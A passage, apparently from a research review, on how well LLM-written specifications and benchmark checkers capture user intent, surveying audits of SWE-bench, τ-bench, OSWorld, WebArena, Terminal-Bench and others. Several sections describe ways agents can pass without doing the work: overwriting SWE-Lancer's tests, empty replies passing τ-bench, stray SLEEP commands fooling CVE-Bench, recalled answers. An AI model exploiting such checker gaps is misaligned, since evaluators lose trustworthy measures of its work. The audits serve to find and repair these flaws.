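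The postconditions caught 64 of the 525 bugs, about one in eight. That total pools two models and two ways of prompting them, and the best single combination of model and prompt caught 47, or 9 per cent. The researchers also discarded false alarms by using the repaired code, which a developer looking for an unknown bug doesn't have. In the best combination, 73 per cent of single attempts compiled, and 39 per cent compiled and accepted correct code on every test. So nearly half of the postconditions that compiled would have rejected correct code on some test. The models date from 2023, and newer ones would probably do better.

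Newer benchmarks require more complete specifications. For *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026) wrote 40 new tasks and had 24 models write each task's full preconditions (what the input must satisfy) and postconditions as Python functions. The models did better on preconditions, and no model got all the tasks right, though the wrong answers from commercial models were often nearly right. Some specifications passed the researchers' handwritten tests but failed when the researchers added automatically generated ones. Dai and colleagues cite a similar 2025 result by Richter and Wehrheim for specifications that GPT-5 wrote for HumanEval. Among those that raised no false alarms, only 39.5 per cent rejected every faulty program the researchers tried.

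Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report much lower scores in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*. They asked six models to specify the HumanEval problems in the language of Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A specification counted as a candidate if it provably accepted all the right outputs, about 756 per problem, and a model failed to prove that it accepted any of ten wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28 per cent of the problems, and the weakest, DeepSeek-V3.1, on about 1 per cent.

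But a language model also had to write the proofs, and it could fail to prove something true. Yang and colleagues checked this with specifications that experts had written and reviewed by hand over several person-weeks. The best proving model could show that these specifications accepted all the right outputs for only 30 per cent of the problems. A score of 28 per cent is therefore close to what the experts' specifications could have earned, and we can't infer much from it about how often Gemini misunderstood the task. The gap between the best and weakest models is more informative, although the tests of the experts' specifications don't show how much of it comes from each model's writing style.

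### Agreement between separate attempts

Without trusted outputs, one option is to have a model formalize the same request many times and take the most common specification. This fails if the model keeps making the same mistake. One HumanEval problem asks for the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Dai and colleagues had a model specify this 30 times. Five attempts were correct, but eight shared an error that allowed −1 for every list. For [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], the right answer is 1 (counting positions from 0), but the most common specification would also have accepted −1.

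Their remedy is to make the model write the specification in two different notations. A program cuts the model's first attempts into fragments and builds two small languages from them. It cuts them differently for each language, so the model can't turn one version into the other just by renaming parts. The model then formalizes the request in each language, and the system accepts a specification only if a solver proves that the two versions mean the same thing. The table shows the percentage of accepted specifications that were correct. LiveCodeBench is a set of harder competition problems.

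| Problems and model | Every valid attempt | Most common answer | Two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, GPT-5.4 mini | 21 | 42 | 52 |
| HumanEval, Qwen3.6-Flash without reasoning | 38 | 63 | 68 |
| HumanEval, Qwen3.6-Flash with reasoning | 49 | 70 | 81 |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.4 mini | 9 | 28 | 50 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-Flash without reasoning | 21 | 44 | 56 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-Flash with reasoning | 32 | 61 | 69 |

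Here, a specification counts as correct if it rejects every faulty program, never rejects a correct output, and is confirmed by the solver to accept at least 80 per cent of the correct outputs. The threshold is below 100 per cent because the solver sometimes runs out of time.

The system is more reliable partly because it often gives no answer. It accepted a specification for 30 per cent of the HumanEval problems and 9 per cent of the LiveCodeBench ones. Choosing the most common answer instead produced a specification for 73 and 49 per cent. The system's low acceptance rate is reasonable, since the first attempts contained a correct specification for only 39 and 13 per cent of the problems. But between a fifth and a half of the specifications it accepted were still wrong. Using two notations made shared mistakes only somewhat less common. Among pairs of wrong specifications, the proportion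 with the same meaning fell from 25 to 22 per cent on HumanEval and from 10 to 6 per cent on LiveCodeBench.

Disagreement between the two versions may be more useful than agreement. Another problem gives two words and asks whether the second, or any rotation of its letters, occurs inside the first. It doesn't specify the answer when the second word is empty. In one notation, eight of ten specifications returned "no" for the empty word, and in the other all ten returned "yes". The benchmark's answer is "yes", but the problem's wording supports either. The results from either notation alone would have suggested that the request was clear.

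### An exact statement of an easier problem

A formal mathematical statement can miss what its author meant, even though every term in mathematics can be exact and a computer can check every step of a proof. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of problem 124 in a public list of the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. The proof was valid, but the formal statement was easier than the question Erdős had published with three colleagues in 1996.

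The problem starts with a set of whole numbers, called bases, each at least 3. Subtracting 1 from each base and adding the reciprocals of the results must give at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of the bases in the set, using each power of each base at most once. The difficulty depends on whether 1, which is any base raised to the power zero, counts as a power.

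If it does, a short argument is enough. The argument takes all the powers in order of size. If N is the next power, the powers of a base d that are smaller than N add up to at least (N − 1)/(d − 1). By the condition on the reciprocals, the total over all the bases is at least N − 1. So if the smaller powers can already make every whole number up to their total, they reach at least N − 1, and including N extends the run without a gap. Repeating this step covers every whole number.

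Without the 1s, the smaller powers add up to less and the argument fails. Some sets of bases can't work at all. For example, if every base is even, every sum is even. The 1996 paper therefore required that the bases have no common factor, and Aristotle's proof does not address that version of the problem. Erdős omitted this requirement when he stated the problem elsewhere, so he may have meant to include the 1s.

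### What a few questions can settle

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that only the user can confirm that a specification matches the intent. Lahiri reaches the same conclusion, as do Dai and colleagues. Councilman and colleagues describe the intent as a set of acceptable programs. In their description, the user can't list the programs in this set, and no computer can test whether a given program belongs to it. For example, someone who asks for "a file at /some/path" probably has a view about who should own the file, but the request doesn't state it.

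An optimistic reply is that the user needs to answer only a few well-chosen questions. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) built and tested TiCoder, a system that has a model write many candidate programs and many tests. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and shows the user the test that divides the candidates most evenly. The user says whether the output is right, and TiCoder discards the programs that disagree with the user's answer. If each question splits the candidates in half, three answers are enough to choose among eight.

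In their user study, 15 people each worked on three programming tasks. In each task, they had to find the one correct program among five. A model had supplied the four faulty programs, and a researcher had added the correct one. Participants chose correctly 40 per cent of the time with no help, and 84 per cent of the time when they first judged two tests as right or wrong. When they had to supply the tests' outputs instead, they chose correctly 64 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than with no help. Lahiri describes the participants as professional developers, but the study lists nine of the 15 under academia.

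One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6], the answer is 0. All participants agreed when they were shown this answer, but half wrote 3 when they had to work it out themselves. It may be easier to recognise a right answer than to produce one, but Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved a 3 if the system had proposed it. A wrong answer here causes TiCoder to discard every correct program.

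The researchers also ran TiCoder on larger sets of problems, with a correct program answering its questions in place of the user. On one set, GPT-4's first suggestion was right 67 per cent of the time with no questions, 82 per cent after one and 84 per cent after five. Because this simulated user never makes a mistake, Fakhoury and colleagues treat the figures as an upper bound.

The method also depends on the candidates disagreeing. If every program makes the same mistake, no test separates them on that point, so TiCoder won't ask about it. The shared errors that Dai and colleagues found suggest that this will happen. For example, an agent might generate a hundred plans for the shared folder that all delete the two-year-old contract and differ only in how they arrange the subfolders. It would then ask the team about the subfolders but not about the contract.

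Councilman and colleagues have the user approve a description instead of examples. The description is a query that reads rather like English but has an exact meaning. Their system, Astrogator, then checks code against the query. The code is written in Ansible, a language for setting up computers remotely. On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified 83 per cent of the correct programs and identified 92 per cent of the incorrect ones. These rates are only useful if the user has understood the query, and in the experiment by Siu and colleagues, plain English did not make people better at spotting a faulty specification.

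### What short functions leave out

A checker has the full input and output of a function that removes duplicates from a list, but setting up a computer can go wrong in places the checker doesn't cover. Councilman and colleagues found generated code that was supposed to set a variable called "key" in a system file. The code searched for a line beginning with those letters, which meant it could overwrite a different variable called "keys". The result would still satisfy a postcondition that checked only the new value of "key".

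Lahiri lists such side effects among the open problems, along with requests to change existing software, where the user also wants everything else to keep working. Results so far are worse on more realistic material. With the simpler prompt, GPT-4 avoided false fails in 77 per cent of its attempts on HumanEval but at most 39 per cent on the Java projects. Longer tasks also need more conditions. If a task needs 20 conditions and a model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it gets all 20 right only 36 per cent of the time.

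The scoring method carries over to the folder example better than the scores do. Suppose the team has approved a folder of 200 files, all recent except for 12 old contracts that are in the register. This folder meets the two-clause condition, which requires every registered file to be there and no other old files. Someone could delete one file at a time from a copy and run the checker after each deletion. The checker would detect the deletion of the 12 contracts but not of the other 188 files, a score of 6 per cent. This takes a few minutes and needs no formal logic, but it requires a folder that the team has already reviewed and approved.

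## Audits of coding benchmarks

Fixing a bug in a large program is more like an everyday task than writing a short function, because the person reporting the bug describes it in ordinary sentences and often has no particular fix in mind. SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests coding agents on 2,294 tasks of this kind, taken from the code repositories of 12 open-source Python projects. Users of these projects report problems by writing "issues".

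Whoever repairs the problem submits a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers may merge into the code. For each task, the agent gets the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the accepted repair, and must produce a patch (a set of changes to the code). The benchmark then runs two groups of tests that the agent has never seen. The first group fails on the old code and passes with the accepted repair. The second passes on both versions and checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test.

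The issue is the instruction, and the hidden tests are the checker. Most of these tests come from the pull request, whose author wrote them to confirm one specific repair, so they may fail other repairs that would have satisfied the person who wrote the issue.

### Where Pylint keeps its files

Pylint, a program that looks for errors in Python code, used to store its data in a folder called .pylint.d in the user's home directory. One issue asked for Pylint to follow a common convention that puts such data in ~/.local/share/pylint. The accepted fix used the system's cache directory instead. The hidden test requires that location, so an agent that uses the folder named in the issue fails.

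Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, report that none of the 30 best entries on a public leaderboard passed this task. They had a language model loosen the test to accept any absolute path that names pylint, except the old folder and anything directly in the home directory. All 30 failed patches then passed. The looser test avoids the original's false fail, but they point out that it would also accept /tmp/pylint. That would be a false pass, because /tmp is for temporary files and the issue gives no reason to use it.

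A test that accepted only the two sensible locations would avoid both errors, but someone would first have to decide whether the cache directory satisfies the issue and whether any other location is sensible.

### Three reviews by OpenAI

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the first large review, in which 93 Python developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task on whether the issue was underspecified and whether the tests might reject valid solutions, and one severe rating was enough to flag it. They flagged 38.3 per cent of tasks for underspecified issues and 61.1 per cent for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI excluded 68.3 per cent of the tasks for these or other problems, and chose 500 of the rest to form SWE-bench Verified.

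In one of the flawed tasks, a user of the library scikit-learn noticed that a function ignored one of its arguments, and asked whether he was missing something. The maintainers decided to phase the argument out. The hidden test requires a warning in the exact words they chose in the pull request discussion, which the agent can't see.

OpenAI admits that its screening was probably too strict. Still, GPT-4o's best success rate rose from 16 per cent on the original benchmark to 33.2 per cent on the new one, and it also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if many of the excluded tasks had been unfair and not merely hard. However, the two rating scales covered only problems that can make correct solutions fail. Reviewers could note in a free comment that a test was too easy to satisfy, but nobody rated every task for this.

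The research group Epoch AI later estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that the model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of these tasks.

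In 35.5 per cent of the 138 tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One such task asks for a diagram-drawing tool to read type hints, but its tests import a function called get_annotation, which the issue never mentions. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description left out. For example, one pull request fixed three reported faults in a mathematical function, but the benchmark's description covered only the third. Another 5.1 per cent had miscellaneous flaws. OpenAI's summary describes all 59.4 per cent as having tests that reject correct solutions, but by its own breakdown only the first two groups, 54.3 per cent, clearly fit that description.

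An agent can still pass such a task if it has seen the answer before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an edit_only parameter, and the model recalled in its reasoning that the Django web framework had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. Its pass is therefore very weak evidence that the instruction was clear.

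OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer and harder tasks whose instructions include lists of requirements. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after a third review. An automatic filter picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4 per cent of the whole set), while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken.

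This review also counted misleading instructions and weak tests, which let incomplete work pass. The human reviewers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent in the agent-assisted review. A model can therefore pass a task that counts as broken. The best models had reached 80.3 per cent on this benchmark, and if 27.4 per cent of the tasks are broken, at most 72.6 per cent are sound. So the models must have passed some broken tasks, either because the tests were weak or because the models guessed or remembered what the tests required.

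### Wrong patches that pass

Other researchers have looked for false passes by adding tests. In one Django task, the agent has to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can hold only text. The accepted repair converts the password to text first. The original test uses only the password "secret", so a patch without the conversion passes, even though it would fail if someone had entered the password as a number. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that the benchmark had accepted 25 patches with this fault.

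*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a similar case from the plotting library seaborn, which mishandled missing values when it fitted a curve. The test only covers what happens when both coordinates have missing values, so it accepts a wrong patch. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests and corrected the program that reads the test results. This exposed 169 wrongly accepted patches in SWE-bench Verified and changed 24.4 per cent of the leaderboard's rankings.

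Estimates of the share of false passes vary a good deal. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis which found that 12.75 per cent of 251 patches written by an early GPT-4 agent were wrong but passed. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied three newer agents in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* The benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 7.8 per cent of the accepted patches failed.

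Wang and colleagues then had a language model write tests on which an accepted patch and the official repair behave differently, and it succeeded for 29.6 per cent of the patches. Because a patch can behave differently without being wrong, they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6 per cent of them certainly wrong. From this they estimate that about 11 per cent of all accepted patches are wrong.

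Yu and colleagues tested more aggressively. They first generated tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests did not run. Then they had a model write plausible but wrong patches, kept those that still passed the tests, and wrote further tests to reject them. They strengthened the tests for half of the 500 tasks. Of 11,041 accepted patches from the top 30 entries, the new tests rejected 2,184, or 19.8 per cent.

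The new tests could themselves be too strict. Yu and colleagues took precautions against this, such as checking that the tests accept rewritten versions of the official repair. But their summary of the Django issue does not mention non-text passwords. Arguably any competent developer would allow for them, but the new test could also be seen as requiring an unstated detail, which is the fault OpenAI's reviewers objected to. The 19.8 per cent is probably best understood as the share of passes that stricter tests overturn. The 11 per cent comes closer to the share that a person would call wrong, but it rests on a small sample from older agents.

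### What maintainers would merge

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, instead asked whether the people responsible for the code would accept a patch. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 tasks, and 47 of the original human repairs. The maintainers were not told which patches came from people.

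The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human-written patches, although their projects had previously merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so a model with a rate of 34 per cent would score 50 per cent. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

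Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. An earlier and smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), found mostly faults of the latter kind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38 per cent of its attempts at 18 tasks from two other projects. METR's staff examined 15 of its patches and thought none could be merged without changes. Of the four that had passed the tests, only one had a fault in its core function, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation. The staff estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix.

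Whether a badly documented patch that works is a false pass depends on whose intent counts. The user who reported the fault may be happy with it, while the maintainers have to look after the code for years. The agents also had only one attempt, and METR notes that human contributors normally get to revise their work after comments. Some of the rejections behind the 68 per cent figure may reflect changed standards or the lack of the projects' usual automatic checks, but they suggest that a condition that matched all the maintainers' past decisions would often fail to match their present ones.

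METR also showed the maintainers 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that the automatic tests had rejected. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. The way the samples were chosen may explain the apparent conflict with OpenAI's 59.4 per cent. OpenAI had selected tasks that a model often failed, and METR's 31 patches were not a random sample either.

### Detecting overspecified tests

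A single wrong patch that passes is enough to expose a weak test, but correct patches that fail are harder to recognise because somebody has to judge them against the issue, which makes reviews slow and expensive. Aggarwal and Hu tried to automate this judgement by giving two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the instruction and the tests, and asking whether every correct repair by a competent developer would pass. They count a task as overspecified if both models answer no.

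On tasks set aside to check the method, the pair flagged 89 per cent of the 112 tasks that earlier human reviewers had found overspecified and 4 per cent of the 94 that seemed fine. On the full benchmarks, it flagged 23 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35 per cent of those in SWE-bench Pro. Some of these flags could be mistaken because the models did not see the repository, where existing code might settle a detail that the issue leaves open.

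Aggarwal and Hu therefore loosened the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified, as in the Pylint example, and ran them on 2,186 patches that had failed, of which 61 per cent now passed. Any loosened test will let more patches through, so they also forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29 per cent of the failed patches passed those. Most of these passes came from just five tasks. In four of the five, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected had fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

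TRAE, the agent that led the leaderboard in the study by Yu and colleagues, also appears in these results, so the same patches can now be scored in three ways.

| Tests applied to TRAE's patches | Tasks passed, of 500 |
|---|---|
| Strengthened by Yu and colleagues | 311 (62.2%) |
| Original | 394 (78.8%) |
| Loosened by Aggarwal and Hu | 439 (87.8%) |

The two corrections concern different patches, since one removes passes and the other removes fails. If both were entirely right, and the 45 patches that passed only under the looser tests would also pass stricter ones, TRAE would have solved 311 + 45 = 356 tasks, or 71 per cent. The original score of 78.8 per cent would then be only moderately too high, despite including 83 false passes and leaving out 45 correct patches. These errors partly cancel in the total, but they matter to anyone who has to decide about a single patch.

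In *Benchmark Factory*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) built similar benchmarks from code changes at Meta. The agent under test receives the title and summary of a change, and a language model grades its patch by comparing it with the patch Meta merged. Engineers checked 58 verdicts on 30 randomly chosen tasks and considered 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the model failed a patch that should have passed, on a task whose description omitted details in the merged patch, such as the priorities of certain items.

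When Shahidi and colleagues hid the merged patch from the grader on 51 tasks, the grader passed between 90 and 100 per cent of each model's patches, compared with 64 to 73 per cent when it could see the merged patch. The merged patch evidently supplies requirements that the description lacks. Some of these are arbitrary and others are probably things the engineers needed, and a grader that sees only the description has no good way to tell them apart.

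### Whether repairs converge

Careless drafting may explain some of these problems. The pull request that fixed three faults needed a description of all three, and one extra sentence could have told agents to name their function get_annotation. Aggarwal and Hu's results offer some support for this explanation. The model produced a usable looser test for 93 of the 108 flagged tasks it worked on, usually by changing about 11 lines.

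The other reading is that each repair exposes another unstated expectation. Every task in SWE-bench Verified had passed three reviewers without a serious objection, yet Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged almost a quarter of them. The instructions in SWE-bench Pro often state the names and messages that the tests check for, yet the judges flagged over a third of its tasks. Aggarwal and Hu also describe SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a corrected version whose makers revised 102 tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow. Aggarwal and Hu did not use the corrected tasks as examples of sound ones, because they might have other unstated requirements.

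None of these sets is a proper test of the second reading. SWE-bench Verified was made by discarding bad tasks, not repairing them. SWE-bench Pro's tasks are different and larger, with more details to specify, so its higher rate doesn't show that fuller instructions fail to help. In a proper test, the same reviewers would examine the same tasks after each round of repairs and check whether new faults become rare.

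Most of the faults reported in these reviews concern details that somebody knew but left out. This is underspecification, which, unlike open texture, can be removed once someone points it out. For individual tasks, the first reading therefore seems closer to the truth. It is harder to choose what to repair. Loosening a test risks false passes, and tightening it risks false fails. Adding the missing detail to the instruction avoids both, but the instruction is then no longer the one a person wrote. To specify get_annotation in advance, for example, someone would have had to design part of the solution. That work is worthwhile for benchmark makers, who will use each task thousands of times, but probably not for a team that wants its folder tidied once.

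### From the hard tasks to all tasks

OpenAI found flaws in 82 (59.4 per cent) of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that a model often failed. Even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16 per cent of the benchmark would be flawed, which is above Epoch AI's estimate. The 59.4 per cent rate cannot be applied to the other tasks, because unfair tests themselves cause models to fail. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 85 per cent of the tasks that none of the top 30 entries solved, and 5 per cent of the tasks that at least 90 per cent of those entries solved.

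A review of failed tasks is also a poor way to find false passes, because it leaves out the tasks an agent passed. Yu and colleagues began with accepted patches and found weak tests in half the benchmark, but that approach reveals little about correct solutions that the tests reject. Judging how far to trust a pass also requires knowing how often the agent's solutions are correct overall.

The review of SWE-bench Pro has a similar limitation, because the engineers did not examine the 445 tasks that the automatic filter had cleared. Its figure of 27 to 34 per cent is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate for the whole set. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent audit of every task that found 15 to 24 per cent unsolvable. This category is narrower than the review's because it excludes tasks with weak tests, which are easy to solve.

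Shahidi and colleagues drew their tasks at random, but a sample of 30 leaves a wide margin of error. They found that 69 per cent of verdicts were correct, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 53 to 83. If about 20 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed, a random sample of 165 would be enough to estimate the rate to within about five percentage points. That is not many more than the 138 tasks OpenAI's engineers reviewed. The estimate would still apply only to problems for which somebody had managed to write a test.

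## Audits of desktop, web, terminal and tool-use benchmarks

Software projects usually come with tests, which the makers of SWE-bench could reuse as checkers. Tasks like rebooking a flight or submitting an expense claim don't come with tests, so benchmarks for them need new checkers. These tasks are also more like tidying a shared folder than repairing a program.

### States, texts and judges

Many of these benchmarks compare the state of a system after an agent's run with a target state. τ-bench, for example, tests agents that serve the customers of a simulated airline or shop. A language model plays the customer, and the agent can look up and change records by calling tools. Each task has a correct sequence of tool calls, as Keren, Calderon and colleagues explain in *A Matter of TASTE* (2026). Running that sequence on the starting database produces the target state. The agent passes if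 its run ends in an equivalent state, whichever tool calls it made.

OSWorld tests agents on a desktop computer, with 361 tasks in ordinary programs such as a browser and an office suite. A script inspects the machine after each run. Epoch AI notes that an agent is not penalized for reaching the target through unintended actions.

WebArena, in which agents use copies of shopping, forum and other websites, also grades written answers. According to *WebChoreArena* (2025), its checkers can require an exact match with the correct answer, look for that answer anywhere in the reply, or use a language model to judge whether the reply means the same thing. Some other benchmarks use a language model for all of their grading.

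A checker that tests the final state can still miss part of the request. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), which describes a successor to OSWorld with 108 much longer tasks, gives the example of a user who wants the shortest walking route. If the checker tests only the waypoints, a driving route passes. The user said "walking", so this check departs from the instruction's literal wording as well as its intent. Adding a condition for the mode of travel would fix the check, once somebody had noticed the gap.

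### Passing by doing nothing

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* separates faults in the task from faults in the grading. Task validity means an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark claims to measure. Outcome validity means a pass shows that the agent completed the task.

Some customers in τ-bench ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the database should end in the same state as it started. An agent that sends only empty replies also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes these tasks. They make up 38 per cent of the airline tasks and 6 per cent of the retail tasks. On the airline tasks, the agent that sent empty replies therefore outscored one built on GPT-4o, which passed 35 per cent.

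The paper says this flaw violates task validity, because an agent needs no knowledge of ticket rules to stay silent. It also counts the flaw against outcome validity, and from the customer's perspective the result is a false pass.

The researchers turned the two ideas into a checklist and applied it to ten well-known benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. For state comparisons, a reviewer using the checklist looks at whether the target covers every state a successful run could reach, whether the checker also inspects things that should stay as they were, and whether a trivial change could produce the target. The clause that keeps registered contracts in the shared folder is a check of the second kind.

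SWE-Lancer, a set of programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password and score 100 per cent. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, varied the numbers in its inputs but not their shape or memory layout. This inflated the rate of correct results by about 31 percentage points. In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser had broken because live websites had changed. According to the paper, this lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points, the largest drop that 13 broken tasks out of 46 could cause.

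The silent agent and the 100 per cent score show what a checker would accept, but not what agents usually do, so an audit of ordinary runs has to start from the records of those runs.

### What recorded failures turn out to be

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed existing public records of 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They went through each run step by step, examining the screenshots and the agent's actions and stated reasoning. Two language models labelled all 150 runs. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed, without seeing the models' labels or each other's.

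| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Agent really failed | Checker too strict | Task broken | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Of the recorded failures, 81 per cent were real, 10.7 per cent were successes wrongly scored as failures, and 4.7 per cent came from broken tasks. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. On AssistantBench, which uses the open web, an agent looking for somewhere to eat met a search engine error and then a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out. WebArena's text matching marked an agent's correct list of five book recommendations as a failure.

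No wrong verdicts were found in WorkArena, perhaps because its tasks concern records in ServiceNow, a business program. A field in such a record, such as the status of a support ticket, either has the right value or doesn't. With only 24 cases, the result could also be luck. The overall figures also depend on who labels the cases. On the 104 cases that people reviewed, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7 to 20.2 per cent across the four sets of labels.

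Most of the real failures had little to do with interpreting the instruction. In the largest group, 36 of the 122, the agent repeated an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen stayed the same. Only 18 failures violated something the task specified.

A larger review of one benchmark found a similar rate of false fails. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) checked every failure of a GPT-5.5 agent in four set-ups, each covering the same 165 web tasks. They overturned a verdict only if the record showed that the agent had satisfied the request. They overturned 47 of 468 failures (10 per cent), which raised the success rates by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points.

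The false fails also distorted a comparison between action limits. In one set-up, raising the limit from 15 to 25 seemed to reduce the number of solved tasks from 49 to 43. After correction, the numbers were 58 and 57, so most of the apparent drop came from the checker's errors.

Neither team reviewed runs that had been marked as passes, so their corrections could only raise scores. This matters for WebArena because the checklist study found that its checkers can also be too lenient. They ignore irrelevant additions to a correct answer and accept an empty reply on tasks whose correct answer is "N/A".

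The share of fails that are false also rises as agents improve. Suppose a checker rejects 5 per cent of right results and never accepts a wrong one. If an agent gets 30 of 100 tasks right, the checker fails 71.5 results on average, and 2 per cent of those fails are false. If the agent gets 95 right, the checker fails 9.75 on average, and 49 per cent of those are false. Fails are therefore less trustworthy for a good agent than for a poor one, although passes are more trustworthy.

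### Tasks that no agent passes

Terminal-Bench gives agents tasks to complete by typing commands into a text terminal. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) studied records from the development of the benchmark's third version, covering 639 scored tasks, 28,801 runs and $105,933 of spending on agents. On 125 of the tasks, no agent had an honest pass, meaning a pass in an ordinary run rather than one where the prompt told the agent to pass by any available route.

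The records also included control runs, in which the task author's reference solution should pass and an empty solution should fail. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues combined these runs with logs and review notes, and gave each of the 125 tasks the first label that applied.

| What the records show | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The author's own solution fails | 14 |
| Faults in the computing environment cause at least half of the failures | 8 |
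| Agents can pass only by defeating the checker | 4 |
| The author's solution passes every time it is run | 78 |
| None of these | 21 |

The researchers call the 78 tasks "certified-unsolved". Agents failed one of them 33 times after long attempts, while all 18 attempts at a task in the second row ended in a technical fault before any real work began. Both tasks have a success rate of zero. The certification is often weakly supported, since only 25 of the 78 reference solutions had more than one recorded run.

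This procedure is better at telling hard tasks from broken ones than at telling hard tasks from badly stated ones, because whoever wrote the reference solution knows what the checker tests for, even if the instruction doesn't say it. The SWE-bench task whose tests required a function called get_annotation could also have passed this procedure.

Better evidence about unclear instructions comes from 555 submissions that the benchmark's maintainers rejected. A language model read the discussions and picked a main reason for each rejection. On average, agents passed 17 per cent of the time on tasks rejected as ambiguous or underspecified, 18 per cent on tasks rejected as broken or unpredictable, and 10 per cent on tasks rejected because the checker was too closely tied to one solution or the task was too hard. Someone therefore has to read the instruction to tell whether a task with a low pass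 rate is hard or unclear.

### Repairs and their costs

Having another person follow an instruction can show whether it contains enough information. Two people independently completed every task in *OSWORLD 2.0*. The median task takes about 1.6 hours, so if the average is similar, the 108 tasks took them about 350 hours in total. Keren and colleagues check the tasks they generate with an agent, which takes less human labor. The agent receives the correct tool calls in shuffled order with some details removed, and has to reach the target state by talking to the simulated customer. Success shows that the task is possible, but the hints may include something that the customer would never have mentioned.

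Reading tasks and records takes less time than redoing the tasks. Reviewers of *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) read all 580 tasks and found that 101 needed correction, although the researchers had already checked the reference solutions by replaying them. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* that three experts spent 89 hours in total on 496 recorded runs, or about 11 minutes per run.

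An audit for false passes looks for ways to satisfy the checker without doing the task. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can break into websites. In one kind of attack, the attacker makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The checker searched the database's log for the command SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even where it never ran. The checklist study found that this had inflated success rates by 32.5 percentage points, and the study's researchers corrected the checker.

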